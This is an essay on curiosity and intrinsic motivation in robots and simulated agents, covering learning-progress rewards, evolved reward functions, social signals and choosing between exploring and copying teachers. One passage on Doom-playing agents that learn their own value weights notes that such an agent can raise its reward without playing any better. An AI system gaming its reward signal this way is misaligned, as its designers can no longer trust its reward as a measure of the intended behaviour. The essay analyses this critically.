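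The psychologist Alison Gopnik gives imitation more credit than Sutton does, but she separates imitation, which passes on what somebody already knows, from discovery, which finds out something nobody has shown the learner. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik illustrated the difference with a problem in which someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Past associations suggest the ruler, because it belongs with the compass in a pencil case, but the teapot works because it has a round base to trace. Children are good at seeing this, and they learn about causes by trying things out as well as by watching. Gopnik has continued to compare children with machines, most recently in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), which uses stories of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital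 child.

Gopnik's distinction is easiest to apply to facts and tools. A girl who traces the teapot can see at once whether she has drawn a circle, but she can't check in the same way whether honesty should count for more than sparing her grandmother's feelings. She can find out how her grandmother takes the truth and how she herself feels afterwards. To decide which matters more, though, she needs something she already cares about. Curiosity can therefore give her new things to value only if some other part of her is ready to value them.

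## Robots driven by novelty, interest and competence

A child's curiosity is hard to study by itself because hunger, affection and family life also affect what she does. Engineers can isolate curiosity in a robot by writing a rule that rewards only learning, then watch what the robot comes to pursue. Simulated evolution can also produce such rules, but people wrote the ones in the best-known curious robots.

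### A reward for getting better at predicting

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a robot to move on to harder activities without a teacher, as infants seem to. Infants often ignore the toy an adult holds out and go for the keys or a magazine. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had proposed that the situations people find most rewarding lie between the familiar and the completely new. To build this into a robot, Oudeyer and colleagues needed a number that would be high in such situations and low elsewhere.

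Some earlier designs made the robot seek large prediction errors, but some things stay unpredictable however long a robot studies them. Such a robot might discover that it bounces off a wall in a slightly different direction each time, and keep ramming the wall.

Oudeyer and colleagues' method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, instead rewards the speed at which errors shrink. The robot repeats four steps:

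1. It predicts what its sensors will register after an action.
2. It performs the action and records the squared difference between the prediction and the result.
3. It adds this error to a list for that kind of activity, and calculates how far the average error has fallen.
4. It chooses its next action from the kind of activity where the average has been falling fastest. About a third of the time it acts at random instead, which lets it notice when something else has become learnable.

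The reward is the result of a subtraction:

learning progress = average error earlier − average error now

Each average typically covers about 25 errors, and the earlier average ends 15 errors before the later one. Suppose a household robot can press a light switch, roll a ball or watch a television that shows only static.

| Activity | Average error earlier | Average error now | Learning progress |
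|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch (already mastered) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ball (learnable) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Television (pure noise) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for reducing its prediction error rolls the ball, whereas one that sought large errors would watch the television. Once the error for the ball stops falling, perhaps at 0.05, the ball gives no more reward than the television does, and the robot turns to whatever has begun to yield progress.

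Keeping a separate list for each kind of activity prevents a mistake that affected some earlier systems. With a single list, a robot's error would drop from 0.90 to 0.01 when it turned from the television to the light switch. It would receive a reward of 0.89 for changing activities, although it had learned nothing.

The robot works out for itself which kinds of activity exist. It starts by treating all its experiences as one kind. When it has stored too many, it divides them in two at the sensor reading or motor setting that makes the outcomes within each group most alike. As these groups fill up, it divides them in the same way. Each group gets its own predictor and list of errors.

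### From looking to biting

In their first experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues simulated a two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that reacted to sound. The robot set its wheel speeds and the pitch of a tone, then predicted how far away the toy would be. One range of tones made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove.

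For about 250 steps the robot used the whole range of tones. Then it mainly used the tones that brought the toy to it, which were the easiest to learn about. When it could predict the result almost perfectly, it switched to the tones that stopped the toy and varied its driving. It rarely used the tones that made the toy move at random. A robot that chose all its actions at random learned faster at first, because from the start a third of its tones stopped the toy, but the curious robot soon overtook it. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot learned to predict its distance from the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as the random robot.

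The second experiment used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat. One toy was for biting and another was for knocking with a leg. The robot could turn its head, swing its leg and crouch to bite. Its sensors detected only whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

In one run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, the robot began with random movements and then spent a while looking around. Next it bit in all directions, mostly at empty air, and then swung its leg without looking at anything in particular. It went back to looking, this time around one of the toys. It started biting the toy it could bite only after this, and later it repeatedly knocked the other toy.

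Each run with the real robot took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the play mat on them, and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. In every run, the robot reached a period when it often succeeded in biting one toy, and in 78 per cent of runs it reached a period when it often succeeded in knocking the other. In 34 per cent of runs, the robot followed the full sequence, looking first and then making clumsy attempts before successful ones with both toys. In some runs it concentrated on knocking before biting, much as some infants crawl before they can sit.

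For a time, the robot pursued the toy persistently, as if biting it were its purpose. Its designers had given it a biting movement but had not programmed it to bite the toy, and its reward function had no term for toys or biting.

However, its value system stayed the same. The robot earned points only for learning progress, at the same rate throughout. The toy had value in the reinforcement-learning sense because biting it led to progress, until the robot mastered the bite. Oudeyer and colleagues mention that a designer can add other rewards, each with its own weight, but the robot cannot add rewards or change their weights itself.

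### Four value systems on one robot

Merrick noticed that researchers had tested different drives on different robots, with different learning methods and measures, so nobody could say how much the choice of drive mattered. She built a crab-like robot from a Lego Mindstorms kit, with one motor for the legs on each side. It could sense the direction and position of its motors as well as its own tilt and acceleration. She ran it with four value systems:

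- *Novelty:* a situation earns most when the robot has never met it or has not met it for a long time. The reward falls with repetition and recovers during absence.
- *Interest:* a moderately novel situation earns most, and a very familiar one earns a negative reward.
- *Competence:* a situation earns a point while the robot is still getting better at predicting the reward it brings, and loses a point otherwise.
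- *Random:* each situation earns a random number between −1 and 1. This served as the baseline.

The learning method was otherwise the same. The robot always took the action with the highest expected reward, so any exploration had to come from the value system. Each value system had five runs of 4,000 steps, or about half an hour. Merrick looked for cycles, which are sequences of postures that the robot repeats. She measured the share of time the robot spent in cycles, how many it learned, how long they were and how often it repeated them.

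Merrick found that all three drives produced significantly more stable behaviour than random rewards, with no statistical difference among the three. Even the robots with a drive spent more than half their time outside learned cycles. Robots driven by novelty or interest repeated a cycle for a short while and came back to it up to three times, while those driven by competence repeated it for longer and generally did not return. The most commonly learned cycles were three actions long under novelty, two under interest or competence, and one under random rewards, which usually meant holding a posture.

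Most of this behaviour was very simple, such as stopping one motor and moving the other back and forth to raise and lower the legs. Some cycles were as long as 106 postures but had no clear function. The crab never learned to walk. An earlier robot, the Ant, did learn a walking cycle of ten postures, but it had one motor for all its legs, and its reward function already favoured movement because it penalised staying in the same posture.

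Even a small change by the designer to the interest drive can greatly affect a robot's behaviour. When Merrick removed the negative reward for very familiar situations, the robot stood still for the whole run. Its interest in its starting posture shrank to a tiny positive number, but this was still higher than its reward estimate for every untried posture, which was exactly zero. Its behaviour was also extremely stable, which is why Merrick warns against reading the stability score on its own.

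Merrick's results also weaken one argument for learning progress. Novelty did about as well as interest even though the robot's sensors were noisy, whereas Oudeyer and colleagues had expected noise to trap robots that seek the unfamiliar. Merrick argues that random readings do not recur consistently enough for the robot to learn to seek them. That may hold for scattered sensor noise, but a television showing static in a fixed place would be a harder test, because the same action would lead to something unfamiliar every time.

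None of these drives gave the crab a new value. It stored only one policy at a time and kept rewriting it, so it could not build up a collection of habits either. Merrick suggests letting such robots store several learned cycles and giving them further motives, such as keeping up their energy or their balance. Storing cycles would preserve more of the robot's skills. An engineer could enlarge its value system by adding the further motives, but the robot would not have developed them itself.

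### How value spreads to a predictor

A built-in reward can nevertheless make other things valuable to an agent. Oudeyer and colleagues kept this process out of their experiments to make the results easier to interpret, so their robots considered only the progress they expected from the next action. Most reinforcement learners also take later rewards into account. One common method is the temporal-difference update, which changes the value of a situation each time the agent passes through it:

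new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × value of the next situation − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it got plus what it now expects to get later. The learning rate sets how much of this gap the agent corrects in one update. The discount makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

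A child who likes biscuits can come to like the rattle of the tin. Suppose the cupboard door creaks, the tin rattles, and she gets a biscuit worth 10. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9. On the first day she expects nothing, so the rattle gains 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, while the creak gains nothing because the rattle had no value yet when she heard it. On the second day the creak leads to a rattle worth 5, so the creak gains 0.5 × (0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. The rattle then rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5.

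| Day | Biscuit? | Value of the creak | Value of the rattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Yes | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | No | 6.19 | 4.38 |
| 5 | No | 5.06 | 2.19 |
| 6 | No | 3.52 | 1.09 |

Value spreads back from the biscuit, first to the rattle and then to the creak, and fades in the same order. On day 4 the creak still gains value because the child hears it before she finds the tin empty. After that, each disappointment halves the rattle's value, and the creak's value falls after it. The values fall because each is an estimate of future biscuits, which the child corrects whenever she hears the sound and gets no biscuit.

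However, she corrects the value only when she hears the sound. If her parents had thrown the tin away after day 3, the rattle would have kept its value of 8.75 indefinitely, because nothing would have contradicted it. A value that outlasts its source may just be an estimate the agent has had no chance to revise.

Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) simulated the brain in *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, the best-known attempt to show that a value system itself can change in this way. They start from neural value systems, structures whose activity reflects how adaptive an animal's behaviour is. These structures respond to cues that mattered in evolution, and the researchers call this innate value. Their signals reach large areas of the brain and influence which connections change, making adaptive behaviour more likely.

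In a later commentary, *From Objective Anchoring to Subjective Dwelling*, Wu explains that experience could change the connections leading into the simulated value system, so that the system could begin to respond to new cues. Friston's group compared the intact model with one in which they had cut a connection, and found that acquired value made the model learn conditioned responses much more efficiently.

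This is a larger change than any in the curious robots. The AIBO learned which activities would earn its one reward, whereas the simulated brain's value system began to respond to a new cue. That cue got its value from predicting an innate one, however, which leaves open whether it would have kept that value once the two stopped occurring together.

In *PVLV*, O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues offer a later model of the brain's reward signals as an alternative to temporal-difference learning. One system deals with primary rewards, such as food, and another learns about the cues that go with them. Someone could therefore point to the component that holds an animal's acquired values. But those values would still depend on primary rewards, because a rattle that goes with a biscuit would matter to the animal on account of the biscuit.

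### Agents with several values

More recent agents have several built-in values, so the weights of those values could change even if the list did not. *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cognitive Modeling* tested this in scenarios based on the shooting game Doom. The agent's four values were its health, its ammunition, the rewards the game gave for its task, and the number of enemies it killed. Each began with a weight of 0.25, and the agent learned the weights along with its actions.

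In two scenarios where the agent had to survive attacks by monsters, one version of it shifted almost all the weight to killing enemies, leaving the other three weights near zero. In a third, where it had to fetch a vest from the far end of a corridor, that version ended with a weight of about 0.6 on the vest and about 0.4 on killing. The paper likens the agent to a brave hero in the survival scenarios and a spy in the corridor, and compares this process to how people build their value systems through experience. A second version, which used a different learning algorithm, kept its weights close together in the two survival scenarios.

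These agents did change how much each thing counted. But the method rewards the change itself, because an agent that can choose its own weights can raise its reward without playing any better. Suppose that in one minute it loses 2 points of health and 1 of ammunition, and gains 1 for surviving and 3 for kills. With equal weights its reward is 0.25 × (−2 − 1 + 1 + 3) = 0.25. If it puts all the weight on kills, the same minute earns 3. Weight will therefore tend to move to whatever the agent can collect most of. A student who could choose which exam questions counted would likewise pick the ones she answered best, which wouldn't show that she had come to care more about those topics.

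The simulated household agent in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, a paper from April 2026, cannot change its weights because its designers fixed them in advance. They derived its seven values from Schwartz's ten by dropping power, tradition and universalism, which they thought did not apply to a single agent at home. They split security into care for the body and care for the surroundings, and merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship". They replaced self-direction with "enrichment", the satisfaction of everyday rituals such as tidying up before relaxing.

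A language model generates a list of goals that should score well under these weights, such as having a full cup on the table. It then critiques and revises the list up to four times. A conventional planning program works out the actions for each goal or determines that the agent cannot reach it. After each success, the language model reviews the remaining goals and may combine some of them.

The researchers gave the agent five sets of weights and started it either rested or exhausted. On average it gained 17.08 units of weighted value, compared with 7.60 to 11.91 for four other designs, and it performed about 16 types of action, compared with 7 to 11 for the others. Another language model did the scoring, but its scores agreed well with human judgments in a check with 13 people. But the agent's behaviour reflected its assigned priorities no more closely than the other designs' did. On a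 scale where 1 is a perfect match between the assigned ranking of values and the one inferred from behaviour, it scored 0.80 and the others scored 0.75 to 0.81.

When an agent with the weights of an "achiever" started out exhausted, it went to bed before turning to its projects. Its weights were the same as on a day when it started rested, though someone who saw only the exhausted day might have thought it cared more about rest than achievement. Agents that started in the same state but had different weights also behaved differently, with the "hedonist" choosing leisure and the "steward" cleaning.

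The paper describes seeking information as a means to objectives that somebody has already set, and argues that an autonomous agent should act to maintain its values instead. This makes curiosity less central than it was for Oudeyer and colleagues, but it does not let the agent acquire values. Enrichment is one of its values because the researchers listed it. Even the agent's knowledge of the home is limited to rules written in advance, so it cannot discover that a bowl would also work as a lid.

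### New goals or new values?

The best argument that an inner drive can enlarge a value system is that people may acquire many of their own values this way. If people are not born wanting money but come to want it because it predicts food and comfort, it would be strange to say that they value it but a machine with the same history does not. Weinbaum and Veitas suggest that the process can repeat, with each set of acquired values serving as the basis for the next. After enough steps, an agent might care about things with no obvious connection to its original reward. They present this as a hypothesis and leave the mechanism to future research.

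However, a fixed reward explains everything the curious robots did, including when they stopped. If the AIBO were offered a toy it had bitten a thousand times and another it had only begun to understand, it would choose the less familiar one, apart from the occasional random action. It would do so however long it had spent on the old toy, because its reward function gives it no reason to return to what it has mastered. By contrast, a girl who takes up the piano out of curiosity may come to value playing, and still play pieces she has known by heart for years.

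The comparison with money supports this second argument. Most people lose interest in a banknote when the bank withdraws it, just as the child loses interest in the rattle. A miser who keeps hoarding withdrawn notes, knowing they will never buy anything, is a better example of someone who has acquired a new value. None of the curious robots changed in this way. Their drives expanded what they could do and which goals they took up, but the values behind those goals stayed as their designers had set them. The simulated brain comes closer, because its value system acquired new triggers.

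An engineer could build a machine more like the miser by giving a curious robot a storage step like the one in Potapov and Rodionov's learner. The step would pick out activities that once brought much progress and keep rewarding them after the progress ended. The robot might then keep biting its toy for years. Curiosity would lead it to the toy, but the lasting attachment would come from the storage rule, which the engineer would have to write.

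## Simulated agents whose rewards are shaped by evolution

The AIBO's curiosity came from a rule an engineer wrote, while the curiosity of the infant who reaches for the keys is usually attributed to natural selection favouring ancestors who explored. Several groups of researchers have examined this explanation by using a program to search for reward functions for simulated agents. Their experiments show how a drive like curiosity can arise even when the program scores each reward function only by how much food the agents get.

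### Why exploring needs an explanation

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Clark Hull argued that all motivation comes from bodily needs, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, or from things an animal has learned to connect with satisfying them. On this theory, a child explores cupboards because it has found biscuits in them before. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence that led most psychologists to reject this theory. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach such a space. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. The appeal of exploring also lasts, whereas a learned liking, such as a liking for the rattle of a biscuit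 tin, fades unless biscuits keep following.

Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the drive to explore, so exploring is rewarding from the start of life, as food is. But it is not obvious why selection would favour an animal that enjoys exploring over one that enjoys only what directly helps it survive and breed. Reinforcement learning theory does not explain this because, as Singh, Lewis and Barto noted in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, it leaves the source of rewards unspecified.

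### Searching for the best reward

Dog breeding is similar to evolving rewards for simulated agents. A breeder counts how many birds each retriever brings back and breeds from the best. The dogs, unaware of the count, fetch because they like carrying things, and each learns for itself where birds tend to fall.

Singh and colleagues write the breeder's part as a formula, slightly simplified here:

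best r = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

- *A* is the agent with its learning method and its limitations, and *A(r)* is that agent when it learns from reward function *r*.
- *R* is the set of reward functions that the search considers.
- *E* is one environment, and *P* gives the probability of each environment the agent might live in.
- *h* is a life history, the record of everything *A(r)* observes and does in *E*.
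- *F* is the fitness function, which gives each life history a number.
- *𝔼* is the average over environments and over the accidents of each life.
- *arg max* picks out the *r* with the highest average.

In the inner search, the agent spends its life looking for behaviour that brings reward. The outer search compares whole lives and keeps the reward function whose learner achieves the highest fitness. The set of candidate reward functions, *R*, always includes one that rewards fitness itself, so the selected function can never do worse than that one. If the outer search selects a different function, the agent achieves higher fitness by pursuing something other than fitness.

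### A bird that cannot remember where it has looked

One of their simulated worlds has nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and a bird can see it only from the same square. Once the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird plans well but has a poor memory. It counts what has followed each action in each situation, then plans the best course according to those counts. It does not keep track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

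The search covered reward functions with two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The part in the second pair of brackets is 0 when *c* is 1, 0.5 when *c* is 2 and 0.98 when *c* is 50. The search was for the weights *a* and *b* that gave the best average results over 200 sampled environments.

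| Reward function | Weight on eating (a) | Weight on novelty (b) | Worms per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that received a reward only for eating usually got stuck, because its counts led it to expect food where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random did much better. The winning bird checked the corridors systematically, although its expectations about food were just as wrong. It received a reward of 0.989 × 0.98 = 0.97 for taking an action it had not taken for fifty steps, while eating a worm added only 0.147. It still needed that small reward, because otherwise it would have eaten worms only when it happened to be trying out eating.

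The reward for novelty made up for the bird's poor memory. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about human preferences. Someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by simply wanting as many descendants as possible. People lack that understanding, so wanting intermediate things such as food and sex gives them an evolutionary advantage.

### Playing before there is food

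A short life can also limit an agent. In another simulated world, two boxes stand in two of the four corners of a grid, and the agent has to learn where they are. A closed box contains food. Once opened, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The search tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the state of the boxes and on whether the agent was hungry.

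The best reward function that depended only on eating gave the agent −0.01 for every hungry step. Over 100 steps without food, the agent would collect −1 whether or not it opened any boxes, so it had no reason to prefer opening them. The best reward function overall gave −0.05 for most hungry steps but −0.01 when a box was half-open. Over the same 100 steps, an agent that opened a box ten times would collect 90 × (−0.05) + 10 × (−0.01) = −4.6, compared with −5 if it opened none. This agent therefore learned to find and open the boxes while they were still empty, and was ready when food appeared. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas the agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one. Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

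The winning reward function made opening boxes worthwhile for the agent's whole life. An engineer might try to get the same effect with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the end, but the agent gradually learns to ignore them. A shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if it had lasted until the food arrived.

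These searches were much simpler than evolution, with no population or mutation. The researchers chose the components of the rewards, and they included a novelty term in the bird's reward because they expected it to encourage systematic exploration. The experiment therefore shows that selection would favour a taste for novelty if one were available, but not how such a taste first appears.

### Drives and behaviour that evolve together

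Animals' behaviour evolves along with the drives they use to evaluate it. Batali and Grundy (1996) simulated both at once in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*. They argue that an agent that learns must have at least one innate standard for telling whether a change in its behaviour is an improvement. If it had learned that standard too, it would have needed an earlier one to learn it by, and so on. The argument also applies to imitation, because a child who adopts her mother's standards to please her must already care about pleasing her.

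The agents' worlds had sixteen situations, each worth −1, 0 or 1 in fitness, and four possible actions. In one design, each agent had two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that scored the situation that followed. If the score was above 0.5, the agent became more likely to repeat the action, and otherwise less likely. The agents never received information about fitness. Each new generation inherited its networks mostly from successful agents, usually with small random changes. Learning altered only the network that chose actions, and agents did not pass on what they had learned.

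In one world, after 200 generations, these agents averaged a fitness of 0.58 per action, compared with 0.44 for agents that could not learn. Judging situations and predicting the results of actions were each fairly easy in that world, while working out the best action directly was harder. In the other two worlds, learning did not significantly benefit agents of this design. Two other designs gained little or nothing from learning in most conditions.

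The evolved judging networks were inaccurate in useful ways. Batali and Grundy describe an agent in a situation where two of its four actions led to a harmful situation and the other two to neutral ones. Its judging network gave one of the neutral situations a score of 0.745, almost as if it were good. Because of that error, the agent learned to go there and avoid the harm. Selection had favoured judgments that led to good behaviour, whether or not they were correct.

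Later generations also needed to learn less. In one simulation, newborn agents of the 400th generation behaved better than trained agents of the 20th. Selection had turned a learned behaviour into an innate one, an effect the psychologist James Mark Baldwin predicted in 1896.

### Giving up food for someone else

Selection might also produce a drive to help others. Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, in *Emerging Social Awareness* (2011), put two agents in a small world with food. An agent gained 1 point of fitness each time it ate and lost 0.15 for every step it spent hungry, which began after 30 steps without food. Its reward combined these points with two social signals:

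- *Internal signal:* 1 point if the agent was at the food, had been the last to eat and left the food alone, and −1 if it ate again.
- *External signal:* the same points, but only when the other agent was there and trying to eat.

The researchers compare the internal signal to living up to one's own standards and the external signal to other people's approval. Both agents had the same weights, which the search chose to maximize their total fitness. In one scenario, whichever agent ate last started nearer to the only food. Another scenario had two sources of food. In the third, one agent always won when both tried to eat.

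| Scenario | Best weights (own points, external, internal) | Total with best weights | Total with own points only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,356 | −4,030 |
| Two food sources | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 13,970 | 13,629 |
| One stronger agent | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019 | 442 |

Where food was scarce, the social signals greatly increased the total. The agents did not learn to share by imitation, since nobody showed them how.

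Sequeira and colleagues say that sharing had little effect on individual fitness, but they report only totals, and the third scenario suggests otherwise. Agents that cared only about their own points typically let one of the pair starve. A run lasted 100,000 steps, so an agent that was hungry throughout would have scored about −15,000. For the pair's total to reach 442, the stronger agent would have needed about 15,400. With the social signals, an even split would have given each agent about 4,000. Sharing may therefore have greatly reduced the stronger agent's score.

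The agent shared because the search scored the group's total points. A search that scored agents individually might have favoured an agent that kept only its own points, since it might have done better among sharers than the sharers did. The researchers compare their setting to a population of siblings, where natural selection can favour helping because relatives share genes.

They also say that agents disregard each other's needs when food is plentiful. But with two food sources, the best weights included 0.80 for yielding to the other agent. That signal may simply have mattered less because the agents could eat at separate places.

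### A continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic reward

Singh and colleagues conclude more broadly from their experiments that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. They can't be separated by whether the reward comes from inside or outside the agent because, as Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, the signal that makes something rewarding to an animal always comes from its own nervous system. Food is rewarding partly because the animal is hungry, and a monkey's enjoyment of a puzzle depends partly on the puzzle. Innateness doesn't separate them either, since the evidence against Hull suggests that exploring and eating are both innately rewarding.

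They argue that the remaining difference is how directly a behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Eating and sex contribute fairly directly, while childhood play contributes only through the child's later use of what it learned. Even sex only makes descendants more likely, so the difference is one of degree. Barto, Singh and Lewis make the same argument for a continuum in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*.

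This explains why selection would produce both kinds of reward, but it changes what "intrinsic" means. Psychologists use the word to describe a person's reason for acting. People generally have sex for its own sake, yet it falls near the extrinsic end of the continuum. Someone who plays the piano only for a fee has an extrinsic reason, even though music is at most distantly connected with survival. A person's reasons can thus vary independently of the evolutionary history of her drives. The psychologists' distinction still holds, and it is the one that matters when asking whether an agent values something for its own sake.

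### Whose drive is it?

The simulations weaken the idea that drives give an agent values from within, while imitation gives it values from other people. The bird's taste for novelty was its own in that the bird needed no teacher or example to act on it, but an evolutionary search had fixed the strength of that taste before the bird took its first step. The same is true of any influence of genes on human values. Drives and imitation both have sources outside the agent, and one difference is that selection acts before the agent's life begins. As with the curious robots, none of these agents' value systems grew during their lives.

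A defender of the claim can reply that where a value came from does not settle whose value it is. A retriever enjoys fetching even when no breeder is evaluating it. The bird's priorities can also conflict with fitness, the standard that produced them. If one corridor always had a worm, the bird would maximize its fitness by staying there and eating. With the winning reward weights, it would keep wandering off because trying neglected actions would give it more reward than eating, so it would be odd to say that the bird was still pursuing fitness.

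This reply seems right, but it supports values learned by imitation as much as values that grow from drives. If origin does not matter, a girl's honesty can be fully her own even though she copied it from her mother, provided she is honest when her mother is away and still thinks honesty is worthwhile after considering it for herself. The bird could not meet the second condition because it had no way to ask whether novelty was worth pursuing, whereas a person who knows why humans crave sugar can decide to resist the craving.

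The origin of an agent's value can still matter when someone sets that value for their own benefit. Suppose a maker of robot vacuums searched for the reward function that sold the most replacement brushes, and the resulting robot spent its nights scrubbing floors that were already clean. Its owner would have good reason to ask where the value it places on scrubbing came from, even if that value was entirely the robot's own.

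## Agents that choose when to explore and when to copy

The AIBO and the simulated bird had drives but nobody to copy. Most learners in ordinary life have both, and must divide their time between exploring and copying. A boy learning to cook might experiment alone one evening and phone his grandmother the next. Roboticists have built learners that choose between the two themselves, and a group at Google DeepMind has made imitation itself a drive.

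### Curiosity as a reason to ask for help

Socially guided intrinsic motivation is a method in which a robot uses its learning progress, the fall in its errors over time, to choose how to learn as well as what to learn. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2018), in *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals*, gave a simulated robot three ways to learn:

- *Exploring alone:* the robot sets itself a goal and tries out movements to get closer to it.
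- *Mimicry:* it asks a teacher for a demonstration and repeats the teacher's movement with small variations.
- *Emulation:* it asks for a demonstration, ignores the movement, and tries to get the same result in its own way.

A tennis pupil can mimic her coach by copying the swing, or emulate the coach by aiming for the same corner of the court with whatever stroke she has.

The robot groups similar goals together and records how much progress each method has recently brought in each group. It then divides that progress by a cost, which stands for things like the teacher's time:

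interest = average recent progress ÷ cost

In 95 per cent of episodes, the robot picks a combination of goal group and method with a probability that depends on how far that combination's interest exceeds the lowest recorded interest. In the other 5 per cent it picks at random, so it can retry methods that were useless earlier.

Suppose a household robot is learning to stand a glass on a rack and to toss a cloth into a basket. Practising alone has a cost of 1 and copying the resident has a cost of 2, the values Nguyen and Oudeyer used.

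| Goal and method | Progress | Interest | Interest above the lowest | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| Glass, copying | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 44% |
| Cloth, alone | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 33% |
| Cloth, copying | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 22% |

The robot learns more about the cloth by copying, but it practises alone more often because copying carries twice the penalty. Once it masters the cloth, neither method brings further progress there. By then it has also learned the resident's grip on the glass, so copying her and practising alone bring the same progress, 0.04. After the penalty, its interest is 0.04 for practising and 0.02 for copying, and it practises alone two-thirds of the time.

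*The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024), an overview of this research, describes a shift from studying what makes a curious robot explore by itself to studying what could make it go to a teacher. The same drive turns out to explain both behaviors. The robot copies the resident for as long as it learns from her, and what she cares about plays no part in the rule. If she smashed glasses instead of racking them, the robot would learn that just as readily, provided its errors kept falling.

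### Exploring, copying or both

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested the method on a robot arm with one joint. The robot had to learn to throw a ball to a chosen distance and height, and to place the ball at a chosen angle. Placing the ball meant bringing the arm almost to a stop first. One simulated teacher was good at throwing and two were good at placing. The robot misread part of one placing teacher's movements, so mimicking that teacher gave the wrong result, but the robot could still see where the ball ended up.

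Each learner made 8,000 movements. The one that could choose its method had a lower average error than learners that only explored, only mimicked one teacher, or only emulated one teacher. Throwing was easy enough that even random movements worked well. Placing was harder, and a good teacher helped. The learner that could choose rarely mimicked the teacher it misread, but it emulated that teacher as often as it emulated the other placing expert. It spent a steadily increasing share of its time exploring alone.

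The comparison somewhat favored the combined learner, because each learner that only copied was limited to one teacher and one way of copying. The combined learner's preference for exploring on its own was also partly due to the designers, who had set the penalty for every form of copying at twice the penalty for exploring alone.

*Learning a Set of Interrelated Tasks* (Duminy, Nguyen and Duhaut, 2019) tested the approach on tasks that build on one another. A simulated arm could pick up a pen and draw with it, or use two joysticks to move a video-game character. Some teachers demonstrated recorded movements, 85 in total, with between 9 and 25 for each of five kinds of task. The researchers took these recordings from an experienced learner that had made a million random attempts. Other teachers suggested pairs of subgoals, such as moving the first joystick and then the second.

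A learner that only explored, without using subgoals, finished with an average error of 0.17 (a distance scaled to the size of the space) after 25,000 attempts. The learner that combined exploring with both kinds of teaching had a lower error after 500. But teaching made no significant difference on the hardest task, the video-game character. A learner that explored alone and invented its own subgoals did about as well on it after practising it 1,500 times, compared with 160 times for the taught learner.

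*Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Multi-Task Learning Using Transfer Learning to Discover Task Hierarchy* (Duminy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment with an industrial robot arm called Yumi and an interactive table. The arm had to learn to touch chosen points, move one or both of two virtual objects, and produce sounds that depended on where the objects lay. The researchers ran each learner ten times in simulation and tested it on 19,200 goals that differed from the demonstrations.

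| Learner | What it could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explores only | Its own attempts and its own subgoals | Learned to touch the table but never managed a harder task |
| Demonstrations only | 102 recorded movements | Higher error than both combined learners |
| Explores and copies movements | Its own attempts and the 102 movements | Lower error than the demonstrations alone |
| Explores and copies subgoals | Its own attempts, 11 movements, and subgoals on request | Lowest error |

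The second learner represents imitation poorly, because it kept the recorded movements unchanged and never practised. Both combined learners, however, went beyond what their teachers had shown them. The best one spent roughly its first thousand attempts learning to touch the table, mostly without help. It then worked on moving both objects, trying its own subgoals and occasionally asking the teachers. It asked for proportionately more help with harder tasks. On the physical arm, where a single run took a month, it copied mainly at the start and later learned to make sustained sounds, which no teacher had demonstrated.

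Duminy and colleagues conclude that imitation was necessary for the complex tasks and did more than speed up learning. That holds for the simulated table, where an unaided learner never had a first success to build on, but not for the video-game character two years earlier. How much a learner needs a teacher seems to depend on how likely it is to reach a first success by itself.

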